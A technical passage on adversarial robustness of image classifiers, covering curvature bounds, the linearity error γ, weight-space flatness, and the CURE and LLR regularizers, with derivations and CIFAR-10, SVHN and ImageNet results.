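Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues consider a two-class classifier and an image x that it labels correctly. With cross-entropy, the label flips when the loss passes t = ln 2 ≈ 0.69, where the correct class has probability one half. The loss margin c = t − ℓ(x) is how much the loss must rise to reach this threshold. They replace the loss with its quadratic approximation at x and define r* as the shortest perturbation that raises this approximation by c. Length here is Euclidean length ‖r‖, not the largest change to any one pixel.

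Let g be the gradient at x, ν the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian H, and u the matching eigenvector, with length 1. Theorem 1 of their paper holds when ν is not negative:

(‖g‖/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1) ≤ ‖r*‖ ≤ (|g·u|/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/(g·u)²) − 1).

For the lower bound, write α for the length of r*. The linear term g·r* is at most ‖g‖α. The curvature term is at most ½να², because the loss bends upwards fastest along u. Together they must reach c, so

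‖g‖α + ½να² ≥ c.

The left side grows with α, so the α at which it equals c is the lower bound. For the upper bound, we move the image a distance α along u or −u, choosing the sign for which the gradient term does not lower the loss. The approximate loss then rises by α|g·u| + ½να², which reaches c when α equals the upper bound. A fooling perturbation of that length therefore exists, so the shortest one cannot be longer.

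For a gradient of length 1 and a loss margin of 1, in arbitrary units, the lower bound is (√9 − 1)/4 = 0.5 at ν = 4 and (√25 − 1)/12 ≈ 0.33 at ν = 12. As ν goes to zero, it approaches c/‖g‖ = 1, the distance to the threshold when the loss is linear. The upper bound also depends on the overlap |g·u|/‖g‖ between the gradient and the direction of highest curvature, and the two bounds are equal when the overlap is 1. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured an average overlap of 0.43 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images before adversarial fine-tuning and 0.90 after it, both far above the typical value for random directions.

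| Top curvature ν | Lower bound | Upper bound, overlap 0.43 | Upper bound, overlap 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.33 | 1.11 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| 12 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.34 |

The two-pixel loss 0.2a + b − 3ab is exactly quadratic, so the theorem applies to it without approximation. Its top eigenvalue is 3, along (−1, 1), and its gradient has length 1.02. For a margin of 1, the theorem bounds the length of the shortest fooling perturbation between 0.54 and 0.65. That perturbation is about (−0.35, 0.52), with length 0.63. The product term −3ab, which sends FGSM to the wrong corner, also shortens this perturbation, which would otherwise have length 0.98.

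### What the theorem leaves out

Theorem 1 compares losses that share the same gradient and the same margin. If the gradient can change too, a straighter loss may be easier to attack. With zero curvature and a gradient of length 10, the threshold is 0.1 away, compared with 0.33 for a curvature of 12 and a gradient of length 1. A vanishing gradient does not make the image safe either. As ‖g‖ goes to zero, the lower bound approaches √(2c/ν), which is 0.71 at ν = 4.

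The theorem also limits Euclidean length, while the attacks in earlier sections can go to the corners of the ε-box, which lie √d times ε from the image. The same reasoning adapted to the box shows that the approximate loss can rise by at most

ε(|g₁| + … + |g_d|) + ½νdε².

With pixels scaled from 0 to 1 and ε = 8/255, the second term is about 1.5ν.

The most serious limit is the quadratic approximation, which uses derivatives at a single point. The very confident classifier from the previous section has the loss ln(1 + e^(40s − 20)), where s is the average pixel change in units of ε. Its gradient lies along the top eigenvector, so the two bounds coincide. Both give about s = 650 as the point where the loss reaches the threshold ln 2, but the true loss reaches it at s = 0.5.

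A guarantee needs a bound on curvature at every point the attacker can reach. If ν bounds the top eigenvalue throughout a ball around x, Taylor's theorem gives the inequality ‖g‖α + ½να² ≥ c for the true loss, and the lower bound becomes a certificate for perturbations that stay in the ball. *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) computes certificates from global or local bounds on the eigenvalues, for networks with differentiable activations. *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks* (2020) similarly uses the size of the Hessian in a region around the input to prove a minimum size for perturbations that fool the network. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2024) builds up the curvature bound layer by layer. However, bounds that hold everywhere tend to be loose. Ordinary deep networks can have large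 curvature bounds, as *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* acknowledges, and these can lead to small certificates.

### How γ limits the loss inside the box

Proposition 4.1 of Qin and colleagues needs no quadratic approximation. For every perturbation δ in the ε-box,

|ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x)| ≤ |δ·g| + γ.

The change in loss equals δ·g plus the departure from linearity, ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ·g. By the triangle inequality, the absolute change in loss is at most |δ·g| plus the absolute value of the departure. That departure is at most γ, which is defined as the largest departure in the box.

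The two-pixel loss has γ = 3. At (−1, 1) the linear term is 0.8, so the bound is 3.8, and the loss changes by 3.8. At FGSM's corner (1, 1) the bound is 1.2 + 3 = 4.2, but the loss changes by only 1.8, because the departure from linearity there has the opposite sign to the linear term. The largest linear term over the box is also 1.2, so the proposition limits any rise to 4.2, and the true maximum is 3.8. The bound is much looser for the loss s − 3s² on 3,072 pixels, where it is 1 + 3 = 4 and the largest possible rise is 0.08.

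The proposition gives a sufficient condition for robustness. If ℓ(x) + ε(|g₁| + … + |g_d|) + γ is below ln 2, the correct class has probability above 1/2 throughout the box, so no attack of radius ε can change the predicted label. This is true for any number of classes. But measured values of γ are only lower bounds, so the condition can appear to hold when it does not.

### Whether γ can control the gradient by itself

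Qin and colleagues go on to argue that a small γ also forces the linear term to be small, so that training could penalise γ alone. They approximate the loss in a different way from Theorem 1. They keep the curvature of the loss as a function of the class scores, but replace the network with its straight-line approximation in the pixels. The resulting matrix of second derivatives, the generalized Gauss–Newton matrix G, gives

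ℓ(x + δ) = ℓ(x) + g·δ + ½ δᵀGδ + e(δ),

where e(δ) is everything the approximation misses. Rearranging gives ½ δᵀGδ ≤ γ + |e(δ)|.

For cross-entropy, both terms have a simple statistical meaning. Draw a class at random with the model's own probabilities, and look at how much the straight-line approximation changes that class's score. The variance of this change is δᵀGδ. The linear term g·δ is its mean minus the change for the correct class. The correct class, with probability p, contributes p(g·δ)² to the variance, and the other classes cannot contribute a negative amount. Therefore (g·δ)² ≤ δᵀGδ/p, which gives Proposition C.2:

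|g·δ| ≤ √( (2/p) · (γ + |e(δ)|) ).

Qin and colleagues reach this by factorising G. Their Proposition C.1 gives the matching result for squared error, |g·δ| ≤ 2√(2ℓ(x)(γ + |e(δ)|)). Here the linear term is the inner product of the predicted score changes and the error in the network's output. The squared lengths of these two vectors are δᵀGδ and 2ℓ(x), and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives the bound with a constant smaller than the stated one by a factor of √2.

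If e(δ) were zero, the linear term for an image with p = 0.9 would be at most 0.47 in any direction when γ = 0.1, and at most 0.15 when γ = 0.01.

Qin and colleagues state that the bound shrinks with γ provided that e(δ) is negligible, but nothing in the propositions makes it negligible. If γ = 0, the loss is exactly linear in the box, so e(δ) must equal −½ δᵀGδ. Proposition C.2 then reduces to (g·δ)² ≤ δᵀGδ/p, which is true of every network and places no limit on the gradient. This can happen when the scores bend so as to cancel the curvature of the softmax. For example, a two-class network with one pixel could have the loss 0.6 + 0.4a, where a runs from −1 to 1. It gives the correct class a probability of 55% at the clean image (a = 0) and 37% at a = 1, so it is fooled even though γ = 0. Ignoring e(δ) would imply that the slope of the loss is also zero, but it is 0.4.

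There is a simpler route to the same conclusion that avoids e(δ). Cross-entropy is never negative, even at the corner where the linear approximation is lowest. The approximation there is ℓ(x) − ε(|g₁| + … + |g_d|), and the true loss can exceed it by at most γ. Hence

ε(|g₁| + … + |g_d|) ≤ ℓ(x) + γ.

Together with Proposition 4.1, this bounds the loss anywhere in the box by 2ℓ(x) + 2γ. If ℓ(x) + γ is below ½ ln 2 ≈ 0.35, no attack in the box can succeed. For an exactly linear loss, this condition holds for every image whose correct class gets a probability above 71%. The one-pixel example does not meet the condition because its clean loss of 0.6 is too high. Qin and colleagues are therefore right that lowering the clean loss and γ together is enough to rule out successful attacks, as long as γ is the true maximum over the box.

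Their experiments mostly support this. They trained networks with a penalty on γ alone and with the full LLR penalty, which also includes the linear term. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, robust accuracy under their strongest attack was 49.4% with γ alone and 51.1% with the full penalty. On ImageNet at ε = 4/255, it was 41.3% and 47.0% under an untargeted attack. Most of the robustness thus came without an explicit penalty on the gradient, but the linear term added almost six points on ImageNet's larger images.

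### Are networks too linear?

The benefit of a linear loss seems to conflict with the view of Goodfellow and colleagues that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described this explanation as generally accepted. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues instead argue that linearity of the loss near the data is a source of robustness.

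Goodfellow and colleagues start from a linear score w·x, which has zero linearity error. Small pixel changes add up in this score as they do in the FGSM formula. With 3,072 pixel values, weights of size 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the score moves by about 0.96. With weights of the same size on a 224 × 224 colour image, it moves by about 47.

A shift of 0.96 in the score flips the label only if the score started within 0.96 of the boundary. Suppose a logistic regression gives an image a score of 0.5 in favour of the correct class. The attack takes the score to −0.46, and the loss rises from 0.47 to 0.95. The loss is close to linear here, with γ ≈ 0.11, but the image is still misclassified. Low nonlinearity therefore helps only if the gradient is also small compared with the margin. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives the matching condition for linear classifiers: small fooling perturbations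 exist when |w·x| is much smaller than ‖w‖. This is Theorem 1 with zero curvature. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) objects to the linear explanation on the grounds that linear classifiers do not always suffer from adversarial examples. The condition probably answers this objection, since a linear classifier with wide margins and small weights need not be vulnerable to small perturbations.

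So the two positions concern different terms of the same bound. Goodfellow and colleagues explain how the linear term can become large, while Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues show what curvature adds to it. They also use the word "linear" at different scales. A robust classifier has to be nearly constant around each image and still give different answers for images of different classes, and a linear model cannot do both, as Goodfellow and colleagues themselves point out. Adversarial training of a linear model can only change the size of the weights relative to the margins. For logistic regression with labels y = ±1 it amounts to minimising the average of

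ln(1 + exp( ε(|w₁| + … + |w_n|) − y(w·x + b) )).

A deep network has another option, because it can be flat near the data and change steeply elsewhere.

There is also evidence that local linearity does not fully describe ordinary networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) locates the boundaries between a network's linear pieces along a line through the input. The networks were significantly nonlinear even within a small perturbation, and more so in the FGSM direction than in random ones. This fits the large gap between FGSM and PGD on ordinary networks. It does not affect the arithmetic above, since many small changes still add up wherever the gradient is large.

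### Small gradients from saturation

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues warn that a network may not be safe even if its gradient and curvature are small at every test image, because small gradients can be a form of gradient masking.

Walter, Adilova and colleagues isolate the effect in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (2025, published at ICLR 2026). They multiplied the last-layer weights of a ResNet-18 by a factor s between 1 and 100, which leaves the predictions unchanged, as in Croce and Hein's example of rescaled class scores. Under a ten-step PGD attack at ε = 8/255, the network's accuracy rose from 0% at s = 1 to 93% at s = 100, matching its accuracy on clean images. But the adversarial examples they had found at s = 1 still fooled the scaled networks every time.

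As the scale s grows, both the gradient and the curvature at the clean image shrink exponentially. Walter and colleagues followed the loss along the path of a weaker attack and found that a heavily scaled network kept its loss almost constant for some distance before it rose suddenly. The derivatives at the clean image barely reflect that rise, but the true γ includes it. If the wrong class leads by m at an adversarial example before scaling, the loss there is at least s·m after scaling, so the true γ of a scaled network is very large, even if a gradient search fails to find it.

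### Flatness in the weights

That paper is mainly about a different kind of flatness. So far, this section has covered how the loss changes when the pixels change. A large literature on generalisation instead calls a trained network flat if small changes to its weights barely affect the loss. A network can be flat in one sense but not the other.

Walter and colleagues connect the two through the last layer, where the class scores are Wφ(x). Here φ(x) is the list of features that the earlier layers compute and W is a table of weights. Because the scores are a product, a change in the features has the same effect as a change in the weights. If the features become φ + ΔAφ, where Δ is a number and A a rotation or reflection, then

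W(φ + ΔAφ) = (W + ΔWA)φ.

Any change in the features can take this form. If φ is L-Lipschitz, meaning that moving the image by a distance ρ moves the features by at most Lρ, and the features have length at least r, then Δ is at most Lρ/r. A network that is flat in its last-layer weights will therefore tolerate small changes to the image, but only if the earlier layers do not magnify those changes much.

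Their measure of weight curvature, relative sharpness, has a closed form for a single image:

κ = ‖W‖² · ‖φ‖² · (p₁(1 − p₁) + … + p_k(1 − p_k)),

where the p's are the probabilities of the k classes. From it they derive a limit on how much the loss can rise, consisting of a term in κρ² and a remainder in ρ³, and from that a radius within which the network is robust. The radius grows as κ falls, but it levels off at a finite value instead of growing without limit.

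Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, shows that this guarantee fails as stated because it omits the gradient. Walter and colleagues drop the first-order term, arguing that the trained network is at a minimum. At a minimum of the average loss, however, the gradients of individual examples sum to zero but need not each be zero. In Opazo's counterexample, the training set contains the input x = 1 three times, twice with label 1 and once with label 0. The best classifier gives label 1 a probability of 2/3. Moving the input to 0.99 raises the loss on a label-1 example by 0.00232, more than 210 times what the published expression allows.

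Omitting the linear term also matters in trained networks. For 2,048 test images, Opazo moved the last-layer features of five CIFAR-10 ResNets along their gradient by a thousandth of their length. The linear term was typically about ten times the curvature term, and the loss rose by more than the curvature term in every case. The repaired bound restores the gradient and replaces κ with D²/4, where D is the greatest distance between the weight vectors of any two classes. Since D²/4 limits the curvature at every point in feature space, the bound holds without approximation. The resulting radius has the same form as the lower bound in Theorem 1, with ν = D²/4 and c as the tolerated rise in loss. Converting it to a radius in pixels requires L. On the three-example training set, the repaired bound limits the rise to 0.00232, almost exactly the true rise.

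Opazo also shows that κ depends on how the network is parameterized. Adding the same vector to the weights of every class can make κ arbitrarily large without changing any prediction.

### Flat regions where the network is wrong

Walter and colleagues' observations about where adversarial examples lie do not depend on the disputed guarantee. They ran ten-step PGD at ε = 8/255 on ordinary networks and computed the sharpness κ at every step. It rose, peaked around the point where the label flipped, and then fell almost to zero while the loss kept climbing. The attacked images had ended up in what Walter and colleagues call the uncanny valley, a wide, flat region where the network is confident and wrong.

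The pattern follows from the last factor in the formula for κ, which is large when the network is unsure and close to zero when it is nearly certain. With two classes, it is 0.5 for probabilities of 50% and 50% and about 0.02 for 99% and 1%, whichever class is correct. Flatness of this kind therefore measures the network's confidence, not its correctness.

The same holds for flatness in the pixels. Away from the kinks of a ReLU network, the input Hessian also depends on the class probabilities, so both it and κ are close to zero when the network is nearly certain. The loss can therefore have low curvature at an attacked image that the network confidently misclassifies. Computing the input Hessian would have taken too much computation, so Walter and colleagues relied on the scaling experiment to test whether last-layer flatness extends to the input.

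Adversarial training moves these flat regions further from the data. In *The Uncanny Valley*, an earlier version of the work, Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2024) trained a WideResNet-28-4 on CIFAR-10 against PGD at radii from 1/255 to 8/255, then attacked it at 12/255 and 24/255. For training radii up to 5/255, the attack still passed through a sharp region into a flat one, but it needed more steps as the training radius grew. With larger training radii, the attacked images stayed in the sharp region.

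## CURE: penalising changes in the gradient

Adversarial training makes a network's loss surface straighter and the network more resistant to attacks. Theorem 1 gives a reason to think that the straighter surface causes the resistance, but adversarial training changes a network in many ways at once, and some other change might both produce the robustness and straighten the loss. To separate these possibilities, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues penalised curvature directly, without minimising the loss on attacked images, and measured how much robustness followed. They call the method curvature regularization, or CURE.

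### From eigenvalues to a penalty

The penalty should be large whenever the input Hessian H has an eigenvalue λᵢ far from zero, whether positive or negative. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues chose the sum of squares, λ₁² + … + λ_d². This equals the squared Frobenius norm of H, which is the sum of the squares of all its entries. In the two-pixel example, the eigenvalues −3 and 3 give 18, and so do the two nonzero entries of H, which are both −3.

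Computing 3,072 eigenvalues for every training image would take far too long, but random directions give an estimate. Draw a vector z whose entries are independent standard normal numbers, and write it as c₁u₁ + … + c_d u_d, where the u's are the eigenvectors of H. Multiplying by H stretches each part by its eigenvalue, so

‖Hz‖² = c₁²λ₁² + … + c_d²λ_d².

Each cᵢ² has an average of 1, so ‖Hz‖² averages to the sum of squared eigenvalues. Replacing Hz with the finite difference of gradients then gives

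(1/h²) · average over z of ‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖².

The average is exact, but a single draw can be far off. Suppose one eigenvalue dominates. The estimate is then c²λ² for a single normal number c, and about a quarter of draws return less than a tenth of the true value. Averaging over many draws would fix this, but each draw takes another backward pass through the network. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore dropped the random directions and used one direction per image, chosen because the loss is likely to curve strongly along it:

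‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖², with z = sign(g)/‖sign(g)‖.

Here g is the gradient at the clean image, and z has length 1. The weight of the penalty includes the factor 1/h². Training minimises the ordinary loss plus this weight times the penalty.

The two gradients in the penalty are the ones PertAlign compares when it has no random start. PertAlign uses the angle between them, while CURE uses the length of their difference, which also depends on their magnitudes.

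### Why the sign of the gradient

The choice of direction relies on the measured curvature profiles having only a few large eigenvalues, so that a direction overlapping with their eigenvectors covers most of the curvature. If all 3,072 eigenvalues were about the same size, measuring the curvature along one direction would reveal little about the others. Earlier work had found strong curvature along the gradient, and the overlaps of 0.43 and 0.90 between the gradient and the top eigenvector agree with this. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues got almost identical results with the gradient itself, but used its sign because the attacker moves within the ε-box.

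The loss s − 3s² on 3,072 pixels shows how much the choice of direction can matter. Its Hessian has a single nonzero eigenvalue λ, whose eigenvector is the FGSM direction. ‖Hz‖² is λ² when z is a unit vector in that direction, but averages λ²/3072 over random unit vectors.

For ReLU networks there is also a theoretical reason. Away from the kinks, *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries* (2018) shows that the rank of the input Hessian is at most the number of classes, so a CIFAR-10 network has at most ten nonzero eigenvalues at any such point. Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation*, give the Hessian in closed form:

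H = W(diag(p) − ppᵀ)Wᵀ,

where the columns of W are the gradients of the class scores with respect to the pixels and p lists the class probabilities. The gradient of the loss is a weighted sum of the same columns. With two classes, both depend only on the difference w₁ − w₂ between the two columns, so the gradient is exactly parallel to the only eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue. With many classes, Singla and colleagues prove that this becomes approximately true when the network is nearly certain of its prediction and the remaining probability is spread evenly over the other classes.

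This supports CURE's direction only in part. The theorem is about the limit of many classes, and CIFAR-10 has ten. The formula also describes the curvature at a single point, which is never negative, whereas Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured curvature over a finite distance and found some negative eigenvalues. Those must come largely from the kinks, which the formula ignores.

CURE's penalty can also miss curvature because it checks only one direction. The two-pixel loss a + b + 3(a − b)² has gradient (1, 1) at the clean image and everywhere along the FGSM direction, so the penalty is zero. FGSM raises the loss by 2, while moving to (1, −1) raises it by 12. The objective doesn't rule out such loss surfaces, so experiments are needed to show whether trained networks have them.

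### The recipe

CURE starts from a network that has already been trained normally. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-18 and the larger WideResNet-28-10 for 20 epochs with the Adam optimiser, lowering the learning rate from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶. They raised h linearly from 0 to 1.5 over the first five epochs and then held it there. The penalty weight was 4 for the ResNet-18 and 8 for the WideResNet.

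Since z has length 1, a step of h = 1.5 changes each pixel by 1.5/√3072 ≈ 0.027. The paper states that pixel values run from 0 to 255, which would make the step about 300 times smaller than the attack radius of 8. The value h = 1.5 is probably meant for a scale from 0 to 1, where the step is about 6.9/255, just inside the radius of 8/255.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues count two backward passes for the penalty, against around ten for training with a strong attack. CURE's twenty epochs of fine-tuning are also far fewer than a full training run. The saving per epoch can be smaller than the count suggests, because the penalty needs double backpropagation. In *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet-18 on one graphics card and measured about 100 seconds per epoch for ordinary training, and about 500 seconds each for CURE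 and adversarial training with a three-step attack.

CURE and one-step adversarial training evaluate the network at nearly the same perturbed point. One-step training lowers the loss there, which a network can achieve by curving the loss surface so that FGSM finds a harmless perturbation. That curvature would increase CURE's penalty. This probably explains why CURE improves robustness to PGD using only FGSM's direction, whereas Mądry and colleagues gained none by training on FGSM images at ε = 8/255.

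### Results and the word "comparable"

The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, with PGD-20 at ε = 8/255 as the attack.

| Network and test | Ordinary training | CURE | Multi-step adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, PGD-20 | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| ResNet-18, clean | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| WideResNet-28-10, PGD-20 | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |
| WideResNet-28-10, clean | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |

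Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran a similar test with a ResNet-18 on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. They used a slightly smaller h of 1.25 and raised the penalty weight from 4 to 12 during fine-tuning. Under PGD-10 at ε = 12/255, robust accuracy was 0.9% after ordinary training, 28.4% with CURE and 33% with adversarial training. Clean accuracy was 96.3%, 91.1% and 93%, respectively.

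Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe CURE's robustness as "on par with adversarial training" in the abstract and as comparable in the results section. CURE's robust accuracy is lower by 7.4 points on the ResNet-18, 4.4 on the WideResNet and 4.6 on SVHN, so it reaches between 83% and 90% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training. Its clean accuracy is also lower on the WideResNet and on SVHN, by 4.2 and 1.9 points, but 1.8 points higher on the ResNet-18. "Comparable" is fair when both methods are measured against a network with no robustness. It is too generous as a guide to which method to use, and later in the paper Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues themselves call the results slightly worse.

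The size of the gap between CURE and adversarial training is also uncertain, because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did not train the adversarial baselines themselves. They took the CIFAR-10 figures from Mądry and colleagues, who trained their own ResNet variants with a seven-step attack, and the SVHN figure from Buckman and colleagues. Mądry and colleagues had found that larger networks withstand PGD better, so differences in architecture could shift the comparison by several points. Qin and colleagues later retrained CURE as a baseline for LLR, which allows a better-controlled comparison.

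### Checks for gradient masking

CURE can reduce its penalty by shrinking gradients, so gradient masking could account for some of its results. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) notes that any new method that relies on small gradients must now rule out masking.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran two checks on the WideResNet. They first gave the attack more steps. Accuracy was 41.4% under PGD-20 and 41.1% under both PGD-40 and PGD-100, so twenty steps were almost enough. This check would not detect gradients that are too small or misleading to follow, since the longer attacks use the same gradients.

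The second check was SPSA, an attack that estimates the gradient from the network's outputs at random nearby points instead of calculating it. SPSA was weaker than PGD, as expected when the gradients are informative, and left the network with 44.5% accuracy. The paper also compared the two attacks image by image on 1,000 images, using the difference between the scores of the correct class and the adversarial class. Unlike cross-entropy, this difference does not flatten out when a network is very confident. The two attacks reached similar values on all but a few images.

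Together, the checks make severe gradient masking unlikely, but the reported robust accuracy could still be a few percentage points too high. The checks predate AutoAttack, which often lowers published figures by that much.

CURE also flattened the loss surface as intended. The ResNet-18's curvature profile after CURE is very similar to its profile after adversarial fine-tuning. Both are plotted on a scale from −0.04 to 0.06, while the ordinary network's profile needs one from −2 to 4. An estimate of the Frobenius norm from 100 random directions also fell during fine-tuning, although the penalty covers only one direction per image. The network therefore did not just move its curvature into directions that the penalty does not cover, as the loss a + b + 3(a − b)² would allow.

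### Does curvature cause the robustness?

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues conclude that lower curvature is what drives the robustness of adversarially trained networks, and not a mere by-product. The inference would be strong if CURE changed curvature and nothing else, but it also changes the size of the gradient. For a gradient g at the clean image and g′ at the perturbed one, at an angle φ to each other,

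‖g′ − g‖² = (‖g′‖ − ‖g‖)² + 2‖g‖‖g′‖(1 − cos φ).

If both gradients shrink by half and the angle between them stays the same, the penalty falls to a quarter. Training can therefore lower the penalty by shrinking the gradients, by making the loss closer to linear, or both.

Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and compared CURE with a plain penalty on the length of the gradient. They also trained a low-curvature architecture, which limits the curvature of every layer through smooth activation functions and normalised weights but does not limit the size of the gradient. They attacked the networks using PGD, with perturbations of Euclidean length at most 0.2. The Hessian column gives the largest absolute eigenvalue, averaged over test images.

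| Training | Gradient length | Hessian norm | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.7 | 6,062 | 16.1% |
| Low-curvature architecture | 22.0 | 1,144 | 17.7% |
| Gradient penalty | 8.9 | 777 | 38.1% |
| Low-curvature architecture and gradient penalty | 9.9 | 154 | 42.7% |
| CURE | 8.9 | 979 | 39.0% |
| Adversarial training | 8.0 | 501 | 45.0% |

All six networks have clean accuracies between 76.5% and 77.4%, so differences on clean images do not explain the differences under attack.

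The low-curvature architecture and CURE give similar Hessian norms, but only CURE makes the network noticeably more robust. They differ in the gradient norm, which CURE cuts by more than half and the architecture slightly increases. The plain gradient penalty gives the same gradient norm as CURE and nearly the same accuracy under attack, so most of CURE's benefit in this experiment is what one would expect from smaller gradients alone.

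Curvature still matters once the gradient is small. Adding the low-curvature architecture to the gradient penalty cuts the Hessian norm to a fifth of its value with the penalty alone and raises accuracy under attack by 4.6 points, even though the gradient is slightly larger. This fits Theorem 1, in which a steep loss can reach the threshold quickly even if it has no curvature.

Srinivas and colleagues also measure curvature relative to slope by dividing the Hessian norm by the length of the gradient. The average ratio was 271 for the ordinary network, 116 for CURE and 89 for the gradient penalty. CURE therefore reduced curvature relative to slope, but the gradient penalty, which contains no curvature term, reduced it more. This may be because W appears twice in the closed form for H, so smaller score gradients also make the Hessian smaller. It is hard to change the gradient or the curvature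 while holding the other fixed, so even comparing CURE with the gradient penalty does not cleanly separate their effects.

These numbers probably do not carry over to the original setting, because a perturbation of length 0.2 is short. With pixels scaled from 0 to 1, a corner of the ε-box at 8/255 is about 1.74 from a CIFAR image. The effect of the gradient grows in proportion to distance, while the effect of curvature grows with its square, so short perturbations favour explanations based on the gradient.

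A larger experiment avoids this objection. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) trained a Swin Transformer, an image network, on ImageNet with a penalty proportional to ε(|g₁| + … + |g_d|) on clean images only. This sum is the increase in loss that FGSM's linear approximation predicts, and it has no curvature term. The network's robust accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 4/255 was 51.58%, compared with 56.12% for adversarial training with a three-step attack, and each batch took about 63% as long. Clean accuracy was similar, at 77.78% and 77.20% respectively. The penalty reached 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training, a larger share than CURE had reached on CIFAR-10. By the reasoning that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues applied to curvature, this would make gradient size the main factor in robustness.

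But the result depends on the activation function. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues applied the same penalty to two copies of a ResNet-50, one with ReLU units and one with smooth GELU units. The ReLU copy lost much of its clean accuracy and gained almost no robustness, while the GELU copy ended with nearly the same clean and robust accuracy as its adversarially trained counterpart. A small gradient at the clean image helps only if the gradient stays small nearby, and a kink in the activation function can make it large again within a short distance. Smooth units probably supply some of the local linearity that CURE has to impose by penalty. If so, the experiment is evidence against curvature as the sole cause, but it does not show that curvature is irrelevant.

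CURE therefore shows that a penalty aimed at curvature can produce most of the robustness of adversarial training, but not that adversarial training itself works by reducing curvature. The matching curvature profiles are consistent with that explanation, but they would also match if both methods shrank the gradient and the curvature fell as a consequence. Smaller gradients could also explain why curvature fell as PGD-20 accuracy rose during fine-tuning.

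The remaining gap is hard to interpret for the same reason. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that adversarial training might have higher-order effects that a second-order analysis misses, which would mean that curvature is only part of the mechanism. They also suggest that their choices of h and the penalty weight might not have been the best, which would leave their account intact. Two more explanations are at least as plausible. Fine-tuning for 20 epochs may achieve less than adversarial training from scratch. CURE also has no term that directly limits the gradient, so a loss that is straight but steep incurs no penalty beyond the ordinary loss.

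Later methods added such a term. *SOAR* (Ma, Faghri and colleagues, 2020) starts from the same quadratic approximation as Theorem 1 but derives an upper bound on the worst-case loss that contains both the gradient and the Hessian. The linear term in the LLR penalty of Qin and colleagues has the same purpose.

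## LLR: penalising the worst departure from linearity

CURE measures how the gradient changes along one fixed direction, so it can miss curvature in other directions, and it has no term that directly limits the gradient. The local linearity regularizer (LLR) of Qin and colleagues is meant to address both problems. For each training image, LLR searches the ε-box for the point where the linear approximation of the loss is least accurate. It then penalises the size of the error at that point and the change in loss that the approximation predicts there.

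### Attack steps and the shape of the loss

Qin and colleagues motivate the penalty with the CIFAR-10 runs in which they tracked the linearity error γ during adversarial training. The table lists γ and the accuracy of the trained networks. The last column gives accuracy at ε = 8/255 under the paper's strongest attack, the multi-targeted attack described below.

| PGD steps in training | Typical γ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
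|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 10 | 84.42% | 0.0% |
| 2 | about 10 | 83.67% | 0.0% |
| 4 | about 0.1 | 87.70% | 45.91% |
| 8 | about 0.1 | 87.20% | 46.03% |
| 16 | about 0.1 | 86.78% | 46.14% |

Going from two steps to four cuts γ by a factor of about a hundred and raises robust accuracy from zero to almost 46%. Another twelve steps add only 0.23 percentage points. Qin and colleagues think training against a weak attack fails because the network learns a highly curved loss on which a short gradient search works poorly. If a penalty kept the loss nearly linear, a few steps should be enough, and training would take less computation. The table can't confirm this, because γ and robust accuracy changed together. A direct test has to penalise γ and then measure robustness.

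### The training algorithm

For each batch of images, LLR does the following:

1. Compute the loss ℓ(x) and its gradient g at the clean images.
2. Draw a random perturbation δ for each image, with every entry uniform between −ε and ε.
3. Take a fixed number of projected gradient steps that increase the error |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ·g|. Call the final perturbation δ*.
4. Update the weights to reduce A·ℓ(x) + λ·|ℓ(x + δ*) − ℓ(x) − δ*·g| + μ·|δ*·g|.

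The second term in step 4 estimates γ, and the third is the linear term from Proposition 4.1. The numbers A, λ and μ set the balance between the terms.

The search in step 3 resembles a PGD attack. The gradient of the error with respect to δ is ∇ℓ(x + δ) − g, or its negative where the loss lies below the prediction, so each step requires one new gradient. This difference is zero at δ = 0, so a search that started there could not move, which is probably why it starts from a random point.

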